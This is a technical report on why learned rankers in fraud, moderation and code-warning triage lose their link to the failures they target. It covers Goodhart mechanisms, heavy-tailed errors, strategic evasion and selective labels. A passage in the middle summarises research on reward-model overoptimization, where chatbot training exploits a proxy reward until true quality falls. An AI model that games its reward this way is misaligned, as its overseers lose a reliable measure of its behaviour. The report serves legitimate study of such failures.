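# Goodhart effects in learned triage: when ranking features stop predicting the failures they were built to find

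## How a learned ranker chooses what people review

Triage means choosing which few of many items people will examine. Social networks do this with posts, card issuers with payments, tax authorities with returns, and software teams with the warnings that automatic tools raise about code. Most items are harmless, and there are far too many for people to check them all. Many organisations therefore train a statistical model, called a ranker, to score each item by how likely it is to be a failure, and staff start with the highest scores. A failure is whatever the review is meant to find, such as a fraudulent payment, a post that breaks the rules or a warning that points to a real bug, and these real failures are the target.

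A ranker relies on proxies, measurable features that were correlated with past failures, because it cannot measure the target directly. A proxy can lose that correlation when fraudsters change their methods, when platforms rewrite their rules, or when the ranker's own output affects which outcomes the organisation sees. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it to guide their decisions, describes one way this happens. "Decoupling" means a lasting loss of the statistical link between proxy and target, whatever the cause.

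### From item to verdict

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes these steps for card payments. The terminal checks things like the PIN and the balance, and blocking rules then refuse the most blatant frauds within milliseconds. The system then computes features for the remaining payments. These are numbers that compare the purchase with the cardholder's history, such as their average spending, the number of transactions that day, and the location of the previous purchase. Investigators write some scoring rules over these features by hand. One example in the Handbook gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. A model trained on labelled past payments also estimates the probability of fraud.

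Investigators then review the alerts, but they can check only a few a day. They call the cardholder, record the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and return that label to the system as training data for the next version of the model.

*Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of the same process on a social network. Classifiers give each post a "badness score", people review the K posts with the highest scores, and their judgement serves as the ground truth. K is the review budget, the number of items that people can check in a given period.

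In working queues, likelihood is often only part of the score. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists severity and speed of sharing alongside the likelihood of a violation, and *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes queues whose order also depends on how long a review takes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the general point that an item can be very likely to be wrong and still be a poor use of a reviewer's time, if the reviewer can do little about it or the error matters little. Reviewers also don't always follow the order on the screen. Several of the Reddit moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) went first to posts that an automatic filter had caught, often to restore the ones it had removed by mistake.

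The verdicts are also less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests. Even trained annotators agree only moderately on hate speech. Some verdicts no longer come from people. Meta has moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models trained on human reviewers' earlier decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Such a model's label predicts what a reviewer would have decided, so it is one step further from the target than a reviewer's own verdict. Items ranked below the cutoff usually get no verdict, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

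### Class features

Some of a ranker's inputs, such as the amount of a payment, describe a single item. Others place the item in a class that has caused trouble before. This report calls these inputs "class features" because the literature has no common name for them. A class feature can measure how closely an item resembles a known class of failure, or it can give the track record of the item's own class.

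Resemblance features are common in content moderation. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a ranker at Meta that takes in one risk score per type of violation. Some of the scores come from models trained on reviewers' past labels and others from simple patterns that match forbidden phrases. Such features measure likeness, which can mislead. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of the best available classifiers with native speakers' labels for 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score were merely offensive, meaning they contained profane or aggressive language but attacked no protected group.

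A track-record feature is a failure rate. FindBugs, a tool that checks Java programs, has over 400 patterns of suspicious code, and some patterns turn up real bugs far more often than others. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, give the formula for a feature called "defect likelihood", where an actionable warning is one that developers would fix:

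D(p) = actionable warnings of pattern p ÷ all warnings of pattern p

If developers fixed 30 of the last 100 warnings of a pattern, the next warning of that pattern starts with D(p) = 0.3, before anyone has looked at the surrounding code.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, built the same kind of feature for online purchases at Microsoft. They computed the fraud rate of each product, email domain and billing country over the past four and eight weeks, and updated the rates daily. A short-term rate above the long-term rate suggests that fraudsters have just begun to attack a product. A whole country is too broad a class because an attack can move from product to product inside it without changing the national rate, but a very narrow class has too few purchases to give a stable rate.

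These features raised the share of fraud caught by a relative 2.23% for one business partner and 12.3% for another, with false alarms held at 0.5% of genuine purchases. Mao and colleagues split the purchases at random into training and test sets, so the figures compare models within one period and give little indication of how long the gain lasts.

The two kinds of class feature go out of date differently. A phrase-matching rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and a hate-speech score stays the same until somebody retrains the model. A track record updates automatically, but only as fast as outcomes arrive. In Mao and colleagues' system, a reviewer's decision arrives within minutes or hours, whereas a chargeback, the cardholder's formal dispute of a payment, can take weeks or months. The most recent fraud rates are therefore too low until the disputes come in.

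### Precision, recall and calibration

Suppose 100,000 items arrive each day, 500 of them are failures, and staff can review 1,000 items. The ranker puts 400 of the failures into the queue.

| | Failures | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not reviewed | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Two ratios describe how well the queue does:

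Queue precision = failures found ÷ items reviewed = 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%

Recall = failures found ÷ all failures = 400 ÷ 500 = 80%

A precision of 40% may look poor, since six reviews in ten turn up nothing. But 1,000 items drawn at random would contain about five failures, so the ranker makes each hour of review some eighty times as productive. Nor could any ranker do better than 50% here, because there are only 500 failures to fill 1,000 places. For a fixed budget the two ratios are tied together:

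Recall = queue precision × items reviewed ÷ all failures

The organisation knows the precision and the budget from its own records. The last term includes the 100 failures that nobody reviewed, so the organisation has to get it from another source.

This imaginary ranker is good by the standards of hate-speech detection. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of those were in the top 3.2% of scores. At those rates, reviewers would have to read 3,200 of 100,000 tweets to find roughly 145 of the 290 hateful ones, which is a recall of 50% at a precision below 5%. No cut-off on the scores gave both high precision and high recall. The classifiers were therefore too inaccurate to label tweets automatically, but ranking tweets by their scores still saves reviewers a great deal of work.

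Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A ranker is calibrated if its predicted failure rates match the observed ones:

P(failure | score = s) = s, for every score s

To check this, an analyst groups items with similar scores. Of 200 items that score about 0.7, around 140 should be failures. Good ranking does not require calibration. Halving every score would make every predicted rate wrong, but the order would stay the same, so the same items would reach the reviewers.

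Calibration starts to matter when one queue combines scores from several models. Suppose a hate-speech model gives 0.9 to a group of posts, 30% of which break the rules, and a model for graphic images gives 0.6 to a group in which 60% do. Sorting by raw score puts the hate-speech posts ahead of posts that are twice as likely to be violations. For this reason, Garcelon and colleagues call it crucial to calibrate the classifiers before combining them. Calibration also matters when a platform multiplies the probability of a violation by expected views. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) ranks posts by such a product and assumes that the probability is well calibrated and stays fixed while the post is up.

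### Three ways the data can change

Let X be an item's features and Y its outcome, with Y = 1 for a failure. The ranker uses past data to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of failure given the features. Mao and colleagues use "concept drift" for any large enough change in the joint distribution of X and Y. They call the drift "virtual" if P(Y | X) stays the same and "real" if it changes. Virtual drift is more commonly called covariate shift, and real drift is more commonly called just concept drift.

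Covariate shift is a change in which items arrive. Before Christmas a shop's customers may place more of their orders by phone. If a phone order with given details is exactly as likely to be fraudulent as it was in October, the old scores remain right and only the mix of items in the queue changes. (A model that saw few phone orders in training may still score them badly, but that weakness was there all along.)

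A change in the base rate is a change in P(Y = 1), the overall share of failures. Fraudsters find a loophole and place many more orders of the same sort as before. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a single item:

odds of failure given X = (how much more common X is among failures than among harmless items) × (overall odds of failure)

If only the last factor changes, the odds of every item grow in the same proportion. When failures double from 0.5% to 1% of all items, an item with a true risk of 40% moves to about 57%. The scores are now too low, so they are no longer calibrated, but they still rank the items correctly. P(Y | X) has changed, so this is strictly a form of concept drift, but it deserves separate treatment because the order is still correct. However, the queue may be too small for the extra failures. In the running example, about 1,400 items would now score above the old cut-off,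 800 of them failures, and staff can still review only 1,000. Precision rises to at least 57%. Recall cannot rise above 80%, and it drops to about 57% if the ranker orders those 1,400 items no better than chance.

In concept drift in the strict sense, the same feature values come to indicate a different level of risk. Mao and colleagues chart ten products over one spring. On 1 March fraudsters were targeting product B, but by 15 April they had moved to product G. A purchase of B with the same details was then much less likely to be fraudulent, but a ranker that had learned in February to treat B as risky would have kept sending it to reviewers.

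A product's past fraud rate can become misleading even when nobody is trying to evade detection. For example, an advertising campaign that draws honest customers to a product adds only genuine purchases, so the product's fraud rate falls and its past rate overstates the danger for a while.

### Three situations that look alike

If queue precision in the running example is 25% instead of the expected 40%, reviewers find 250 failures a day instead of 400. A class feature may have stopped working, it may never have worked, or the organisation may have changed what it counts as a failure.

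Kang and colleagues found a feature that had never worked nearly as well as it seemed to. Earlier studies had reported almost perfect detection of actionable FindBugs warnings using 23 inputs called the "Golden Features", five of which were track-record features of the D(p) kind. Those studies decided which warnings were actionable by checking whether each had disappeared from the code about two years later. The program that computed the five track records used these same future answers, including the answer for the warning being predicted. Without the five features, precision fell from 0.84 to 0.26 and recall from 0.94 to 0.70. Kang and colleagues also removed warnings that appeared in both the training and the test data, and rebuilt the track records from past information alone. Precision was then 0.32, compared with 0.27 without any track records. The corrected track records carried a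 little information, but a team that deployed the model because of the published figures would have seen its performance collapse and might well have blamed changes in the code.

Decoupling occurs when a feature stops predicting the failures it once predicted. After the 2021 European football championship final, people racially abused Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta quickly built a risk model to flag posts that contained both these emojis and talk of football. Such a feature can work very well while the wave of abuse lasts. Once abusers switch to other symbols, posts with the same emojis are far less likely to be abusive, but the feature still gives them the same high score.

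Redefining the target can change a ranker's precision even when users behave as before. Suppose the platform drops a rule that accounted for 150 of the 400 violations its reviewers found each day. Precision falls from 40% to 25%, although every feature is as closely linked as before to the conduct it was built to find. Such changes are ordinary, since Avadhanula and colleagues note that Meta regularly updates its community standards. The target can also change without any announcement, when analysts assign labels differently. When Kang and colleagues looked four years ahead instead of two to see which warnings had disappeared, the average share of "actionable" warnings rose from 40% to 54%, although the code under test was the same. In one project, the database Derby, the share rose from 10% to 66%.

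New training data can help when a feature has stopped predicting failures. If the definition of a failure has changed, someone first has to relabel the old cases, because otherwise the model will keep learning the old definition. A feature that never predicted failures needs a fair test before anyone relies on it again.

To tell the cases apart, an organisation can sample old and new items, have people judge them all under the same rules, and compute each feature using only what was known when the item arrived. If the feature predicts failures among the old items but not the new ones, it has decoupled. If it predicts them in neither group, it probably never worked. If it does equally well on both groups under the old rules but badly under the new ones, the target has moved. These cases can overlap, because a new rule also gives users a reason to change how they write, so redefining a failure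 one month may cause the feature to decouple the next.

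## Theory: why a proxy stops predicting its target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version gives a reason for the collapse. The reason matters for a review queue because retraining the ranker fixes only some kinds of failure.

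In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms that produce it. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so they accept only cases whose proxy value reaches some threshold. A review queue works in nearly the same way, with the cut-off score as the threshold.

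### Four mechanisms in one queue

The regressional effect comes from noise. Some harmless payments score too high by accident, perhaps because an honest customer shopped at an odd hour from a new address. When staff take the 1,000 highest scores out of 100,000, they collect both truly risky payments and payments that scored too high by chance. The queue therefore contains less fraud than its scores, taken at face value, suggest, even though the underlying pattern of fraud has not changed. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

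The extremal effect appears at unusual values. Suppose a card issuer's past data cover cards with one to ten payments a day, and fraud becomes steadily more common over that range. A simple ranker extrapolates this trend and gives an enormous score to a travel agency's card with 200 payments in a day, although high volume is normal for travel agencies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of such errors. The model may be too simple, omitting terms that hardly matter in ordinary data but dominate at the extremes. Or a different process may operate at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Because triage queues are designed to put extreme scores first, reviewers see these errors early, and their verdicts supply the missing data for the next version of the model.

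In the causal effect, the organisation's own actions break the link between proxy and target. For example, a shop may compute a product's fraud rate from chargebacks. If the shop starts refunding customers before they file a dispute, chargebacks stop and the rate falls towards zero while the fraud continues. An organisation can also change the measure directly. A software team that closes every old warning of one pattern as "won't fix" lowers that pattern's defect likelihood without fixing any bugs.

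A causal Goodhart effect can also accompany a real improvement. Unverified accounts might produce more fraud and more mismatched addresses, so that a mismatched address predicts fraud. Once the shop verifies every customer, that common cause disappears, so fraud falls and mismatched addresses become a much weaker predictor of it.

Finally, the adversarial effect involves other people with goals of their own. A fraudster can keep payments small to stay below the cut-off. Others may want to push items into the queue. Where user reports raise a post's score, a group that wants to silence an opponent can report the opponent's harmless posts in bulk. The errors in the score are then largest for the posts the group wants removed. Incentives can cause similar trouble. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras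 to collect the money. A platform that paid users for each confirmed violation they reported would give them a reason to plant violations.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that the four effects tend to appear in order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. That order fits a system that starts weak and becomes powerful, but it is a poor guide to fraud detection, where opponents are present from the start and have reason to evade even a crude rule.

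### How much noise reaches the top

The regressional effect has an exact formula in a simple case. Let V be how harmful an item really is, measured from the average, and let E be the error in its score, so that the score is U = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. Now define

k = var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

The quantity V − kU has no covariance with the score:

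cov(V − kU, U) = var(V) − k × (var(V) + var(E)) = 0

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. V − kU therefore averages zero at every score, and the average harm among items that score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

If the two variances are equal, k is one half. Items that score 4 then have an average harm of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, error. If the noise variance is four times the variance of harm, k is one fifth, and items that score 4 have an average harm of 0.8.

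Selection is still worthwhile in both cases. With var(V) = 1, the top 1% of items chosen by a perfect ranker would have an average harm of 2.67. The average is 1.88 for the ranker with equal variances, 1.19 for the noisier one, and 0 for a random draw. With noise of this kind, k is always positive, so a higher score always means more harm on average.

A team can also correct for it in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score towards the typical value as the formula does, removes the predictable disappointment. A calibrated ranker already includes this correction. The regressional effect leaves the link between score and harm as strong as before, so it is not decoupling. Decoupling would occur if the noise grew after training, say because many honest customers started to shop abroad. A ranker that had learned k = 1/2 would still predict a harm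 of 2 for a score of 4, but reviewers would find 0.8.

Selection weakens the correlation between score and harm among the items that staff see. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all items but only about 0.30 within the top 1%, because the selected scores lie close together. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that in the normal case this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. An analyst who looked only at reviewed items would therefore find a weak correlation even on the ranker's first day.

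A small average error over all items can also hide a large error among the selected ones. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a method called quantilization, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted population. If the average error in that population is at most c, the average overestimate among the selected items is at most c ÷ f. The same bound applies to a queue that takes the top fraction f of arriving items. Suppose that predicted failure rates are off by 0.2 percentage points on average, and staff review the top 1%. In the worst case, all of that error comes from overestimates in the top 1%, and the queue's predicted failure rate is 20 percentage points too high. If the predicted rate were 60%, staff would expect 600 failures in 1,000 reviews and find 400. The bound holds only while new items resemble those on which the team measured the error.

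### When the errors have heavy tails

In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical essay from 2023, explains that a very high total V + E is therefore most likely to combine a fairly large V with a fairly large E. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, one enormous value is more likely than two fairly large ones. The highest totals then come almost entirely from harm or almost entirely from error, and the component with the heavier tail produces most of them.

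A fraud detection system might rank purchases by price divided by the cardholder's average spending. Purchases on stolen cards often have ratios of five or ten, but an honest customer who buys a car may produce a ratio of 500. If such purchases are common enough compared with very large frauds, the top of the list will be mostly honest purchases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out when this makes the proxy misleading. In one of their cases, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and E follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls as x to the power −β. The average of all errors of at least x is then x + x ÷ (β − 2).

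With β = 5 and a cut-off of 10, a harmless item (V = 0) needs an error of at least 10 to enter the queue. Such errors average 13.3, so its average score is 13.3. An item with V = 1 needs an error of only 9. Errors above 9 average 12, so its average score is 13. Harmless items in the queue therefore score higher on average than harmful ones, and the correlation between score and harm within the queue is negative.

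As the cut-off rises, the average harm in the queue first increases and then falls back to the population average. As long as the errors are independent of harm, even the most extreme selection does no worse than random review.

How strict selection must be before the reversal begins depends heavily on the distributions. When V is bounded and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the reversal can begin once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of V. By that estimate, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for selecting the top 14% or more, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few real rankers are likely to come near that. But if harm also has a power-law tail, the reversal can begin at a much stricter cutoff. In one of their computed examples, it began at about the top one in four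 million, although the noise ratio was 1 in 256. If harm has the thicker tail, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

A queue that reviews one item in a hundred could therefore be far past the point where the reversal begins, or well short of it. The theorems assume particular distributions, so a team would have to estimate the tails of its own errors from verdicts on very high-scoring items. With enough of those verdicts, a flexible ranker can also learn that a price ratio of 500 is less suspicious than a ratio of ten. The reversal is mainly a problem for a ranker that treats every increase in a feature as an increase in risk.

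These calculations rest on two assumptions, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls very strong. The first is that optimisation means keeping the cases with high scores. This is doubtful for training an AI system, but it is almost exactly what a review queue does. The second is that errors are independent of harm, which is much harder to defend for a queue. For example, in fraud review, the most extravagant purchases may come from long-standing customers who are very unlikely to be fraudsters.

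Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, and the average harm above a high cut-off m is approximately

m × (var(V) + c) ÷ (var(V) + var(E) + 2c)

With var(V) = 4 and var(E) = 1, the multiplier is 0.8 for c = 0. It falls to 0.71 for c = 1, because the error accounts for more of each high score. For c = −1, it rises to 1. In all three examples, harm keeps growing with the cut-off, even though the correlation within the selection falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a "benign" Goodhart's law.

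The result is much worse in their other case, where harm is never negative and has a thin tail, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the least harmful items. As the cut-off m rises, the average harm in the selection falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, so the queue ends up worse than a random draw. The average falls in proportion to 1 ÷ m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner error tail. Doubling the cut-off divides the average harm by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4. Thinner error tails therefore speed up the decline here, although they help when errors are independent. This is one constructed way of tying errors to harm, and Majka and El-Mhamdi do not treat heavy-tailed harm. It does show that a team needs to know which items the large errors fall on, as well as the tail of the errors.

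### A controlled test with a stand-in target

In a working queue, behaviour, rules and staff all change at once, so it is hard to test whether selection alone can spoil a learned proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) removed those complications by studying reward models in a controlled setting. Reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Measuring human preferences often enough would have cost too much, so the target was a large "gold" reward model that stood in for people. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the labels.

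For each prompt, a language model wrote n answers. The proxy chose its favourite, and the gold model scored that choice. This method is called best-of-n sampling, and a larger n means stronger selection. Gao and colleagues measured how far the selection moved the answers from their original distribution by a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

With d for the square root of KL, the gain in gold score followed the curve

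R(d) = d × (α − βd)

The coefficients α and β vary with the proxy (this β is not the power-law exponent above). The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and then declines, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain in gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000.

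Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score dropped only after more selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula as above and note that, under it, the gold score rises with the proxy score without limit. They attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal effect. A proxy might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data but false for very long answers. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the curve's shape, and the experiment did not separate the extremal effect from heavy-tailed noise.

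Picking the best of 100 answers by proxy score is about as selective as reviewing the top 1,000 of 100,000 items. The comparison is imperfect because staff review the whole top slice, including items well below the maximum, and their verdicts can be used to correct the ranker, whereas each proxy in the experiment stayed fixed. Nobody was trying to fool the proxy either, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so. In triage, as in the experiment, a learned proxy can fail among the highest-scoring items through selection alone, with no opponent and no change over time. A team can check for this by comparing queue precision at different ranks. If the first 100 items contain a smaller share of failures than the next 900, the highest scores are misleading.

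Later theory concerns a common safeguard in AI training, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the original. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, a 2024 analysis proved that the penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some behaviour always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low penalty and a low true reward. This result is less worrying for triage, which can only select from the items that arrive, whereas training can construct new behaviour that exploits the proxy.

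### When evasion pays

Some of the people who produce the items respond to the ranker. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues introduced a model of this called "strategic classification". *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as one in which an organisation deploys a classifier and people then change their features, at some cost, to get a better result.

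People have a reason to change a feature when they gain more from the change than it costs them. Suppose a stolen card is worth €200 to a fraudster if the payment goes through, and a certain feature raises the chance of being stopped from 10% to 60%. Avoiding that feature is worth €100 on average, so the fraudster gains from any workaround that costs less. Waiting an hour between purchases costs almost nothing, while building up a year of normal purchases on an account is expensive. Other things being equal, the features that cost least to change will stop predicting their target first, and a feature with more weight in the score gives people more reason to change it.

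Ahmadi and colleagues apply this reasoning to an automatic filter on social media. Each user has an intended message x and can shift it towards a popular but harmful trend to win attention. Messages lie on a single scale, and posting z earns z units of attention if the filter lets it through and none otherwise. Departing from the intended message carries a penalty of c × (z − x)². Without a filter, the best choice is to post x + 1/(2c), so when c = 1 every user posts half a unit closer to the trend than they intended.

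Suppose the filter now blocks everything above 4. Users whose intended message is below 3.5 post as before, and those between 3.5 and 4 stop at exactly 4. Users whose intended message x is above 4 can lower it to 4 for a payoff of 4 − (x − 4)², which is worthwhile up to x = 6. Users beyond 6 post what they intended, and the filter removes it. As a result, users with intended messages from 3.5 to 6 all publish posts with the same score. If the penalty for changing a message is four times as large, that range shrinks to between about 3.9 and 5.

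Whether this counts as decoupling depends on what the platform is trying to find. If the harm lies in the wording, a user who tones down an insult has done what the platform wanted, and the feature still measures harm correctly. But if a seller of counterfeit goods replaces a forbidden keyword with a code word, the harm is unchanged and the feature misses it. Ahmadi and colleagues treat toning a post down to meet the guidelines as beneficial. They recommend setting the threshold where many posts are close to it, because this discourages the most users from following the trend, although a stricter threshold may also remove more legitimate speech. They prove that finding the best filter of this kind is computationally hard even for simple linear rules, and tested their approximation only in synthetic environments.

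Users in the model know exactly where the boundary is. In a review queue, the cut-off moves with each day's volume and staffing, and users learn about it only by seeing which posts disappear. Trial and error should make evasion slower and less precise than in the model, so scores are unlikely to cluster as tightly just below the cut-off.

Goodhart himself returned to the problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). He and Hennessy consider a model trained on honest data and then applied to people who can alter their features at a known cost. They find that penalised regression, a standard method that keeps a model's coefficients small to prevent it from fitting noise, produces what they call "Goodhart bias". If the cost of an alteration grows with the square of its size, the bias is proportional to the strength of the common Ridge penalty. For some other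 kinds of cost, they propose working out how people would respond to each candidate set of coefficients and judging the candidate on the altered data. This requires a reasonable estimate of what evasion costs, which fraud teams seldom have.

### When the ranker changes its own data

Evasion is one way a deployed model changes the data it later receives. Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem "performative prediction" in 2020. It also includes changes nobody intends, such as customers leaving a shop after too many false alarms.

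El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two quantities. M(ω) is the performance of an algorithm ω on a fixed test set, such as last year's payments. G(ω) is its performance on D(ω), the data that arise once ω is in use. Developers choose an algorithm by M, but G is the performance the organisation gets. The two can differ even if the algorithm never learns from new data, because deploying it is enough to change the data it receives.

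El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the gap with a simulated recommender system. A user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown before, and the test underestimates how strongly. Across 100,000 random algorithms, test score and true performance had a correlation of 0.8, which would normally look reassuring. Yet the algorithm with the best test score had a true performance of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does show how a test on archived data can miss a failure that begins only after deployment.

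Retraining may or may not catch up. Suppose that two products, B and G, sell equally well, and that a shop divides its reviews between them according to last month's fraud. Let x be B's share of the fraud. Fraudsters move away from the product that gets more reviews, so that

next month's x = 0.5 − r × (x − 0.5)

where r measures how strongly they react. If B starts with 90% of the fraud and r = 0.5, its share goes to 30%, 60% and 45%, and settles near 50%. With r = 1 it jumps between 90% and 10% for ever. Each new model then describes the previous month correctly and the next month wrongly, so retraining on schedule does not help.

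At the settled point both products have the same fraud rate, so the shop can no longer predict a purchase's risk from the product. The shop may still have reason to use the product to choose which purchases to review. If B is easier to resell, fraudsters may be avoiding it only because of the reviews, and would come back if the reviews stopped. A feature can lose its predictive power because using it deters fraudsters, and an analyst who judged it by prediction alone would remove a working defence.

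### Is it Goodhart's law?

Writers disagree about how broadly to apply the name. On a narrow reading, the use of the proxy must cause the failure. Goodhart's sentence fits this reading because it refers to pressure for control, and Manheim and Garrabrant likewise define the effect as a collapse caused by optimisation. On a wide reading, any divergence between proxy and target counts. The regressional effect fits comfortably only under the wide reading, because the noise existed before anyone selected on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. In a recent workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question in efforts to formalise the law.

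For triage, a useful test is to ask whether the link would have broken had the organisation never used the ranker.

| Event | Without the ranker, would the link have broken? | Goodhart on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising brings honest buyers to a product with a bad record | Yes | No |
| Accidental errors inflate the highest scores | The link over all items never broke | No |
| A travel agency's card tops the queue | The link never held at such values | Doubtful: selection only exposes the flaw |
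| A shop refunds customers early in order to lower its recorded fraud rate | No, if the ranker's use of that rate was the motive | Yes |
| Fraudsters leave a product because reviewers catch them there | No | Yes |

All five count on the wide reading, so the label is easy to apply but not very informative. The narrow reading is more useful because whether a case fits it affects the remedy. After an advertising campaign, a ranker retrained on recent data should work until the next outside change. If fraudsters are reacting to the ranker, they can react to the retrained version too, and the shop may do better with features that are hard to fake.

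Nobody observes what would have happened without the ranker, and timing is only weak evidence that the ranker made a feature less predictive. Fraudsters might leave a product soon after a new model arrives because reviewers stopped them, or because the product sold out. The abusers who used emojis after the 2021 football final may have dropped them because Meta caught their posts, or because the match was no longer news. Exempting a random set of payments from the ranker would not isolate its effect either, since fraudsters who cannot tell which payments are exempt would change their behaviour for all of them. It would be better to introduce the ranker in some separate markets before others and check whether the feature loses its predictive power only where the ranker is in use, though this works only if fraudsters in one market do not learn from those in another.

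## Theory: what a review queue's own records cannot show

An organisation's records of what staff reviewed and found cover only the items that the ranker selected, yet these records are usually the first place it looks to check whether the ranker still works. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes do not come from a random sample of defendants. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

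Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution, called contraction, that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, an analyst can take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and have an algorithm detain the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. This works only for rules that release fewer people than the lenient judge did. Similarly, a shop that reviewed 1,500 purchases last Monday can test how well a new ranker picks 1,000 of them, but it learns nothing about the purchases that nobody reviewed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* gives conditions under which an analyst can use differences between decision-makers to determine a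 model's error rate exactly, and bounds on that rate for when the conditions do not hold. A single ranker that applies one cut-off to every item provides no such differences.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians studied the same problem decades earlier. Doctors often give the definitive examination for a disease mainly to patients who have already tested positive on an initial test, which distorts estimates of that test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this "verification bias" in 1983.

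*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the bias with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test detects 80 of them and also gives a positive result for 90 healthy people. If doctors examine all 170 positives but only a tenth of the 830 negatives, they can expect to find 2 of the 20 missed cases. The test then appears to detect 80 of 82 cases, so its recall, in triage terms, looks like 98% when it is actually 80%. Its precision, the share of positives who are ill, is 47% in both the full and the partial data.

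A queue with a strict cut-off is a more extreme case, since reviewers check nothing below the cut-off. In the running example, reviewers find 400 failures and know of no others, so the recall calculated from their records is 100%.

Begg and Greenes correct the bias by assuming that unexamined patients are as likely to be ill as examined patients with the same test result. Alonzo applies this to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who took a heart test. Only 78 of them then had the definitive examination. Of those, 43 of the 50 with a positive result and 15 of the 28 with a negative result were ill, so the test had detected 43 of 58 cases, or 74%. Applying the same rates to all 80 positives and 407 negatives gives about 69 and 218 ill patients, which means the test detected only 24% of cases.

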